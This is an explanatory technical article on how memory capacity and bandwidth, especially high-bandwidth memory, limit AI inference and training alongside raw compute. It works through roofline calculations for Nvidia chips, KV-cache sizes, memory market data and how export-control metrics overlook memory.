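# Memory bandwidth and high-bandwidth memory as limits on AI, beside raw compute

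## What memory does in an AI chip, and how AI computing is usually limited

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits right beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data. Every major maker of AI chips uses it, and it accounts for about half of what an AI chip costs to produce, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). The processor can't work on data until it arrives from memory, so AI chips often sit idle while they wait. Even so, governments that limit AI computing have mostly measured it by the amount of arithmetic, though since December 2024 the United States has also restricted exports of HBM to China.

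### Operations and bytes

The usual unit of arithmetic in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of operations done, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip can do each second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is still the usual point of comparison, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, ten thousand H100s would complete 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their peak speed.

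People often confuse memory capacity with memory bandwidth. Capacity is the number of bytes the memory can hold at once, and bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that move between the memory and the processor. AI Frontiers compares the chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom (capacity) and the conveyor belt (bandwidth). Increasing capacity does not by itself increase bandwidth. If a model is too big for one chip's memory, its operator has to split it across several chips. A model that fits still runs slowly if the bandwidth is low.

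Processors have improved faster than memory for decades, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the widening gap in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most used for AI). The chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took between 3.29 and 3.41 years to double. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and bandwidth about eightfold.

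### What a language model reads from memory

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 GB, and OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 GB.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes the two phases of running the model as having opposite bottlenecks. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It fetches a block of weights once and uses it on every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic per byte fetched and is limited by the processor's speed. In the second phase, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again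 for each token. With a single user, it uses each weight only once per read, so the arithmetic units spend much of the time idle, waiting for data.

Operators recover some of the loss by batching, which means handling requests from many users in one pass over the weights. With a batch of fifty requests, the chip reads the weights once and produces fifty tokens, one for each user.

Batching does less for the other thing the chip must read, the KV cache. To choose the next token, the model relates it to all the earlier ones, a step called attention. For every token so far, that step needs two sets of numbers, a "key" and a "value". Computing them afresh each time would be wasteful, so the chip stores them and reads them back for every new token. Each user's text is different, so each has a separate cache, and a larger batch means more caches to read. For a model that works in 16-bit numbers,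 Patel and Singh give the size of one user's cache as:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

In the formula, the first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Heads are parallel units of the attention step. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token. That comes to 1.3 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000 tokens. The caches for four users with 128,000-token texts take more memory than the model's weights.

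These sizes depend heavily on the model's design. GPT-3 would need 19.3 GB for the same 4,000 tokens, mainly because each of its 96 heads keeps its own keys and values, whereas Llama's heads share eight sets. Patel and Singh see this sharing, and later changes to attention, as a response to hardware in which designers accepted a somewhat more complex model to save bandwidth in decode.

### How an HBM stack is built

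Ordinary DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the main memory of computers and phones) sits on separate chips some distance from the processor and sends data across the circuit board through fairly narrow channels. A standard PC or server module has 64 data connections, while an HBM stack has 1,024 or, in the newest generation, 2,048.

Manufacturers build high-bandwidth memory by stacking four, eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies, thin pieces of silicon that each hold memory circuits. Tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect them. A base die at the bottom of the stack contains logic circuitry that handles traffic between the memory and the processor. The stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with wiring fine enough to carry the many connections between them. The short distance also saves energy. Patel and Singh put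 the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from DRAM outside the processor at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation.

AI chips can also use GDDR, a graphics memory that is slower and cheaper than HBM. Nvidia still fits it to its desktop cards and some data-centre chips. HBM also first appeared in a graphics chip for gamers, AMD's Fiji of 2015, and Nvidia brought it to its data-centre line a year later with the Tesla P100.

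JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, publishes the specification for each main generation. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes.

| Generation | Data connections | Gigabits per second on each | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, first version | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 GB/s | up to 8 GB |
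| HBM2, revised | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 GB/s | up to 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s | up to 64 GB |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 to 9.8 | about 1,200 GB/s | 24 to 36 GB |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | about 2,000 GB/s | up to 64 GB |

The HBM4 figures come from JEDEC's announcement. The HBM2 figures come from JEDEC releases on two Design & Reuse pages, both titled *JEDEC Updates Groundbreaking High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*, the later of which covers the revised version. Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* covers HBM3, and Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, describes the HBM3E that manufacturers ship.

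Products do not always match the standard. Early HBM3 stacks typically held 16 GB, a quarter of the permitted maximum. Speeds can also exceed the standard. Siemens gives a range of 6.4 to 12.8 gigabits per second for each HBM4 connection, and a stack running at the top of that range would move about 3,300 GB/s.

An AI chip usually carries several stacks, and their capacities and bandwidths add together. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* gives the example of a package with eight of those early HBM3 stacks, which together offer 128 GB of capacity and about 6.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 takes up 140 GB, so it would not quite fit.

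Memory companies make the stacks in their own factories, and a packaging plant later joins them to the processor. Until then, the stacks are traded as a separate product, which a government can control independently of the finished chip.

### Who makes HBM, and what it costs

Nearly all HBM comes from two South Korean manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American manufacturer, Micron. Together they controlled 97% of HBM wafer production in early 2026, AI Frontiers reports. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64% to 50%, Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, and Micron's fell from 21% to 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had a tenth of the whole DRAM market by the second quarter of 2026 but was well behind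 in HBM. In February 2026 it was making second-generation stacks and working on the third generation.

HBM and ordinary DRAM share factory capacity, so when AI companies bought more HBM, manufacturers shifted production to it and ordinary DRAM became scarce. Its price rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and faster after that. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the contract price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the standard part in new PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments grew only about 4%, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices.

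By then HBM was no longer the whole explanation. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices fell year on year in the second quarter because HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. In the third quarter HBM revenue nearly doubled but shrank as a share of all DRAM revenue. Counterpoint's analysts point to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and so rely on general-purpose servers with a lot of ordinary DRAM. AI now needs much more memory than the HBM beside the processor, so HBM is an imperfect proxy for the total.

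Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. The research firm TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise another 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% for DRAM including HBM, as Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports. Counterpoint expected HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit, about twice the average for all DRAM. At that price, a 36 GB stack would cost about $1,150. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. That forecast rests partly on further price rises.

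### What the existing limits count

Rules on AI computing come in two main forms, both based on measures of arithmetic. A training-compute cap takes effect when the total FLOP used to train a model passes a set number. Current laws allow developers to exceed that number but impose duties on those that do, so "cap" is a loose term. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total.

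US export controls are based on the chip instead. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from raising or lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers. If a chip's TPP does vary with bit length, the highest value counts. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest controls.

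Researchers often compare stocks of chips using another unit, the H100-equivalent. It expresses total computing speed as a number of H100s, each counted at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A thousand chips half as fast as an H100 count as 500 H100-equivalents.

Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent accounts for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it has the same TPP and counts as one H100-equivalent. But it has 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s. That is 43% more bandwidth for the phase of a model's work in which bandwidth limits speed. A total of the compute used in training also leaves out the memory needed to run the model afterward. The total is final on the day training ends, whether the developer then runs one copy of the model or a million, and running those copies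 takes memory for the weights and for every user's cache.

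## Calculating when memory limits inference

Inference means running a trained model. Either arithmetic or memory can limit its speed, depending on the model, the chip and the number of users. A short calculation shows which one does in a given case.

### The roofline model

During decode a chip works in steps, and each step adds one token to every answer in the batch. In a step the chip has to perform a certain number of operations and read a certain number of bytes. It can fetch the next block of weights while it works on the current one, so the two jobs overlap, and the longer one sets the minimum time:

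step time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

An equivalent test compares two ratios. The first is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the work requires per byte read from memory. The second is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Work is memory-limited if its intensity is below the chip's ratio and compute-limited if it is above. When the two ratios are equal, computation and memory reads take equally long. Engineers call this the roofline model after the shape of its graph, in which attainable speed rises with intensity and then levels off at the chip's peak.

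The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 TB per second, so its ratio is about 591 operations per byte. The ratio depends on which arithmetic speed is used. The chip is half as fast in 16 bits, which halves the ratio. At that precision, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives 214 for the H100 NVL, a version with slower arithmetic and faster memory, and *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives 206 for the H200. Nvidia's specification page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, twice the usual figure, but the chip reaches that speed only when half of the weights are zeros in a regular pattern.

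The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth varies widely between chip designs. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) put Nvidia's Rubin at 758 operations per byte at 8-bit precision and a chip like Groq's LPX at 8.2. The LPX keeps all its data in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor die. This suits decode, but SRAM holds little, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

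### The same model on an H100 and an H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, to stay under US limits on computing speed. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists 96 GB of HBM3, 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth and 296 trillion operations per second. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but 19% more bandwidth.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. With one user and a short text, each step reads all 70 GB and does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations.

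- Reading the weights takes 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds on the H20.
- The arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 milliseconds on the H20.

On both chips, reading from memory takes far longer than arithmetic, so the H100 can produce at most 48 tokens per second and the H20 at most 57. The H20's limit is 19% higher, even though it has a seventh of the H100's computing speed. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put the H20's lead in language-model inference at over 20%.

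As the number of users grows, the time to read the weights stays the same and the arithmetic grows in proportion. Ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 295 on the H100 and 37 on the H20. Total throughput would then level off at about 14,100 tokens per second on the H100 and 2,100 on the H20.

The H20 is also slow at prefill, which is compute-limited. A prompt of 8,192 tokens takes at least 0.6 seconds on the H100 and 3.9 seconds on the H20. For a single user, the H20 makes up that delay only if the answer reaches roughly a thousand tokens. An operator with both chips can avoid the problem by running prefill on the H100 and decode on the H20. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate machines for the two phases are already common, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, gave decode ten times as many machines as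 prefill for its V3 model.

### Adding the KV cache

Suppose the model has the shape of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, with 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. If the cache is also in 8 bits, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes, and a text of 8,192 tokens takes 1.34 GB. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 has 10 GB left, enough for seven users with texts of that length. The H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 19. Both chips run out of memory before they reach the batch size at which arithmetic would limit them.

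The table adds the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic but has more and faster memory.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms | 14.6 ms |
| Arithmetic for one user | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Users with 8,192-token texts that fit | 7 | 19 | 52 |
| Step time with all of them | 23.7 ms | 23.9 ms | 29.1 ms |
| Tokens per second, all users together | about 300 | about 800 | about 1,800 |

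On these figures, the H200 produces six times as many tokens as the H100, although the two chips count the same under export rules and in H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* describes the H200's decode advantage more modestly, as materially better speed per chip at a similar hourly price. The example exaggerates the gap because 70 GB of weights nearly fill a single H100. The result also depends on how much memory the software keeps free. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) used 90% of the chip's memory in its serving tests, and at that setting the H100 has room for one user and the H20 for twelve.

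Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but each user's cache must be read separately. At a batch size of 50, the chip does 100 operations per byte of 8-bit weights it reads, instead of two. In this model, 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, so eight heads use each number in the cache. This gives 16 operations per byte regardless of the number of users or the length of their texts, far below either chip's ratio.

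Davies and colleagues calculated the combined effect for the same Llama model with 32 users. Its intensity is 59 operations per byte when each text has 1,000 tokens, but falls to 20 at 128,000 tokens because the caches grow larger than the weights. Adding users raises total output only while there is memory left for their caches, so *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) treats memory capacity as the limit on throughput.

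### Splitting a model over several chips

A group of chips can split one copy of a model, so that each chip stores and reads only its share of the weights. Their memory capacities and bandwidths add up. Eight H100s have 640 GB, of which the weights take 70 GB. The rest can hold the caches of 424 users with 8,192-token texts, or 53 per chip, compared with seven when each chip holds all the weights.

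Batches of that size change the comparison with the H20. Each additional user adds about 161 billion operations per step, including attention, and 1.34 GB of data to read, or 120 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so H100s stay memory-limited at any batch size. An H20 can perform only 74, so a group of H20s becomes compute-limited at about 83 users. Eight H20s are still faster than eight H100s up to about 144 users. Beyond that the H100s are faster, and with full memory they can produce about 17,800 tokens per second, compared with 14,700 for the H20s.

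Longer texts favor the H20s again. Above about 15,000 tokens per user, reading the caches takes so long that the H20s, too, are memory-limited at any batch size, and they keep their 19% lead. Which chip performs better therefore depends on whether the operator serves many short conversations or fewer long ones.

All of this assumes that the chips cooperate without delay. Davies and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia's research arm, add a term for the time chips spend exchanging partial results:

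step time = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (reading time) + waiting time

One worked example uses a hypothetical chip with 96 GB of memory, 4 TB/s of bandwidth and 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chips exchange results three times per layer, and each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. A single user running the 70-billion-weight Llama with a 4,000-token text would get 486 tokens per second from eight chips, about 1,200 from 32 and about 2,100 from 128. Going from eight chips to 128 gives 16 times the bandwidth but only 4.3 times the speed, because with 128 chips the 240 exchanges for each token take 0.36 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes roughly 0.14 milliseconds.

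Davies and colleagues also filled the chips' memory with as many users as would fit. With 128,000-token texts, each user got 41 to 43 tokens per second, for all three models and every size of chip group. This matches the 24 milliseconds it takes to read a chip's 96 GB of memory at 4 TB/s, once for each token. With 4,000-token texts, the batches became much larger, and DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips dropped to 17 tokens per second per user, one of the few cases in which arithmetic was the limit.

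These are upper bounds, since the calculation ignores software overhead and assumes that data always arrives on time. But for DeepSeek-V3 it is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every weight as read in every step, although the model needs only a small part of its weights for each token.

### What measurements show

Published measurements support the split between prefill and decode. In *FengHuang*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reads about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. They add that prefill is also moving toward the memory limit, because newer models use fewer of their weights for each token.

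*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* varied the clock speed of an H200. A lower clock speed slows arithmetic, so it should only hurt compute-limited work. Prefill did slow down. In decode, the matrix multiplications that take up about two-thirds of the chip's time were limited by memory at every clock speed.

Chips may not reach the speeds their bandwidth allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, each serving a single user. The tests covered 44 valid combinations of model, chip and text length, with texts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and each result is the median of 30 decode steps. With Qwen-2.5-7B and the shortest text, the L4, a small data-centre card with graphics memory, reached about 81% of the speed that its peak bandwidth allows. The H100 reached 27%, so it was only about four times as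 fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth.

Chen attributes this to the time needed to start work on the chip. Each token of this model requires about 280 small programs, which the server's main processor launches one after another. Those launches take about as long on any chip, so they take up a larger share of the time on a faster one. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence and launches it at once. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast over ten separate sessions, and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast.

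Launch delays account for only about 30% of the gap in this test. A step on the H100 fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while reading the data at peak bandwidth would take 4.6. *RPU* (2026) suggests a possible cause for the rest. It found that an H100 used 32% of its peak bandwidth in decode spread over several chips, and that the chip reached full bandwidth only when it read more than about a gigabyte at a time. A typical weight matrix is much smaller. The memory itself can go faster, since a program that only read data reached 93 to 95% of an H200's peak, according to *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*.

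Peak bandwidth is a poor guide to a fast chip's speed when a small model serves a single user. It should become a better guide as the amount of data per step grows. With four users, Chen's speedup from CUDA Graphs on the H100 fell to 1.11 times for short texts and 1.04 times for long ones. Chen did not test larger batches, larger models or the specialised software that commercial services use.

### Software that needs less memory

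Developers can also change the model so that it needs fewer bytes, and the savings are large enough to alter the results above.

**Quantisation** stores numbers in fewer bits. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the example model takes up 35 GB, so reading it takes 10.4 milliseconds on an H100, and 33 users fit instead of seven. The time saved in practice depends on the software. On the L4, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights should make each step nearly four times as fast. Chen measured a speedup of 3.59 times with a program written for that generation of chip, 1.38 times with one written for an older generation, and almost none with a third program. Quantisation can also shrink the KV cache, even on chips that cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, because the chip can convert the numbers back after reading them.

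**Mixture-of-experts** models divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion, or 3%, per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Generating a token for a single user takes much less reading and arithmetic as a result, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. Batching also works less well because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses eight of 256 experts for each token, each expert processes an average of one token in 32, so the batch has to be 32 times as large for an expert's weights to be reused as often as weights that every token uses.

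Operators respond by spreading the experts over many chips and serving very large batches, which makes the links between chips more important. DeepSeek calculated that its V4 model needs 1 GB/s of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second so that the chips can exchange data while they compute, without losing time. DeepSeek's software for overlapping communication and computation made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives did, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

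Compressed attention has produced the largest reductions in the key-value cache. Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek's earlier method, which stores one compressed record instead of separate keys and values for every head, cut the cache by up to a factor of ten. DeepSeek's V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens. For a million-token text, its cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's and about 2% of what a common design with eight key-value heads would need in 16 bits.

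*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing one cache between several layers and storing it in 4 bits. This cuts the cache to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. The example model needs 163,840 bytes per token, so a million-token text in V4.1-Flash takes less memory than an 8,192-token text in the example. This comparison leaves out a small, fixed-size cache that V4.1-Flash keeps for the most recent tokens. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache reduces quality only marginally.

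Other developers limit how much of the text the model rereads. Tschand and colleagues call this subquadratic attention, because the work no longer grows with the square of the text's length. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers look back only 1,024 tokens. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, 96 of the 108 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reads full cache entries for only the 2,048 most relevant tokens. That saves bandwidth but little capacity, because the chip must still store the whole cache and scan an index of it to select those tokens.

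**Speculative decoding** reduces the number of times the chip reads the weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one step. If three are right, one read of the weights has produced at least three tokens. V4.1-Flash predicts five tokens ahead and varies how many it checks with how busy the system is.

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity, so it helps the H100 more than the H20. In the example with full memory, an H100 with seven users could check about 40 tokens per user before arithmetic became the limit, while an H20 with 19 users could check about two. Speculative decoding can therefore cancel the H20's advantage, which grows with longer texts.

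Some of the data can also move out of HBM. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. The tables can stay in the server's ordinary memory because the system can compute in advance which entries it will need. Li and colleagues simulated a design in which four chips share a large pool of LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones, and found that it could match eight conventional chips with up to 93% less memory beside each processor. Ju and colleagues simulated stacks of flash memory, which hold 8 to 16 times as much as HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so they put only the weights there and left the KV cache in HBM. With a changed data layout, the system came within 10% of the speed of an HBM-only system. Neither design has yet been shown in working hardware.

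Lower memory use per token does not necessarily mean operators buy less memory. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much cache as its predecessor but has nearly twice as many weights. The maximum text length has also grown, from 8,000 tokens in xAI's Grok-1 to a million in DeepSeek's current models. DeepSeek attributes the demand for longer texts to AI agents that work on long tasks, and it developed V4.1-Flash because the agents' caches were still straining the capacity and bandwidth of its systems.

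## Calculating when memory limits training

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token throughout a huge body of text. Because the text already exists, a chip can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads a weight, much as in prefill. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model first has to generate its own text, which is subject to the same memory limits as decode.

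### Why arithmetic limits most of pre-training

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text. In the backward pass, the chips calculate each weight's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight and the backward pass takes four.

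With 16-bit weights, the forward pass does one operation per token for each byte of weights it reads. An H100 can do about 295 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read a byte, so about 300 tokens per read are enough to keep it busy. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each read of a weight therefore served far more than the 300 or so tokens needed to keep the chip busy.

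A fuller calculation also counts the inputs and outputs of each multiplication. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the size of a typical multiplication for Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion weights. Each chip multiplied a block of 12,288 × 6,144 weights by the data for 2,048 tokens. That takes 309 billion operations and moves about 227 MB in 16-bit numbers. On an H100, the arithmetic would take 0.31 milliseconds and the data movement 0.07 milliseconds.

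Larger batches raise throughput much more in decoding than in training. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 32-fold larger batch makes a training step take 32 times as long, so throughput stays the same. A decode step takes only 2.32 times as long, because all the requests share each read of the weights.

Some parts of pre-training do depend on memory bandwidth:

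- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that pass between layers, and does only a few operations on each number it reads. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat such steps as negligible, because the chip can often do them in the same program as a matrix multiplication, while the numbers are still on the processor.
- **Attention** compares each token with the earlier ones. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the full table of scores has 67 million entries per head, or 8.6 GB per layer in a model with 64 heads. A simple program writes this table to memory and reads it back. A "fused" program works through it in small blocks that never leave the processor.
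- **The optimiser update** reads and writes about 28 bytes per weight and does very little arithmetic on them. Spread over the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its 405-billion-weight model, it would take about 0.2 milliseconds. The whole training step took about six seconds.

Meta's chips averaged 38 to 43% of their peak arithmetic speed. In the single-user decode example above, an H100 reaches about 0.3%.

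### How much memory training takes

Training has to store several numbers for every weight. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way of dividing them among chips, counts the bytes for a typical setup with Adam, a popular optimiser:

| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
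| A running average of the gradient | 4 |
| A running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same total of 16 bytes per weight. At that size, a model with 405 billion weights needs 6.5 TB, the capacity of 81 H100s with 80 GB each.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. In *ZeRO*'s example, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, needs 24 GB for the items in the table and another 60 GB for the activations of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds a third to the computation.

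Meta's 16,384 H100s had 1,300 TB of memory in total, about 200 times the 6.5 TB. Meta needed that many chips for their speed. The run took around two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, so the 81 chips needed to hold 6.5 TB would have taken more than 30 years.

Divided evenly, the 6.5 TB is only 0.4 GB per chip. Meta divided it more coarsely, with many chips holding copies of the same weights, because this reduced communication. Meta also had enough memory to train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations.

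At the frontier, memory capacity affects how efficiently a developer can train a model, but rarely whether it can train the model at all. With half the memory per chip, Meta might have had to recompute activations or divide the model more finely. The finest division in *ZeRO* increases communication by 50%. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same amount of arithmetic, but even DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need only about 26 TB by the same calculation, which is the capacity of 320 H100s, or 2% of Meta's cluster.

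Capacity matters more on small clusters because each chip must hold a larger share of the model. *ZeRO* calculates that a model with 7.5 billion weights takes 120 GB on a single chip, 30 GB per chip on four and 1.9 GB per chip on 64, not counting activations. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for 40 billion weights if the activations took no space. Retraining all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model this way takes at least two such servers. Training on long texts takes more memory. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) estimates that even an 8-billion-weight model can exceed the memory of a small group of 94 GB H100s, depending on how the operator divides the work.

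A developer with too little HBM can move some of the data to the server's ordinary memory, but the transfers take time. *ZeRO* cites earlier systems that spent up to half their training time on them. *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes programs for GPUs, was trained with reinforcement learning on only eight GPUs. Its developers kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory and moved the inference software there too whenever the GPUs had to test the model's programs. A limit on memory capacity would therefore burden people who adapt models on one or two servers more than it would a frontier developer.

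### Data movement in very large training runs

Memory bandwidth could matter more as training runs grow. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to divide each batch among more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length *d* takes about 2*d*³ operations and moves 3*d*² numbers, so multiplying smaller matrices moves more data per operation. With 8-bit numbers, memory bandwidth limits an H100 when the sides are shorter than about 900.

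Developers can make the pieces larger by putting more tokens in each batch, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve each update.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far training could grow under these constraints. They assume that:

- the run lasts three months;
- the model trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of compute;
- each batch has about 4 million tokens and the model has about 100 layers (their full simulation lets both grow with the model);
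- no chips fail.

One analysis found that H100 clusters can train models without mixture-of-experts layers using up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP before each chip does less than 80% of the useful work it could do alone. That limit was about 400 times the largest known run at the time, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer could go further by accepting the waste and buying more chips, until latency makes the run impossible. Latency is the minimum delay before a chip can finish an operation or receive another chip's result, however little data is involved. The calculation is short:

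1. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two more in sequence in the backward pass. That makes 400 for a model with 100 layers.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds including communication, so a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens each, they cover about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with about 440 trillion weights. Training it takes six operations per weight per token, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

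Three separate hardware properties are involved: memory bandwidth, network bandwidth between chips, and latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested improvements to the network and latency. In their baseline, NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, joins only the eight chips in a server.

| Cluster of H100s | Largest efficient run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
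| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |

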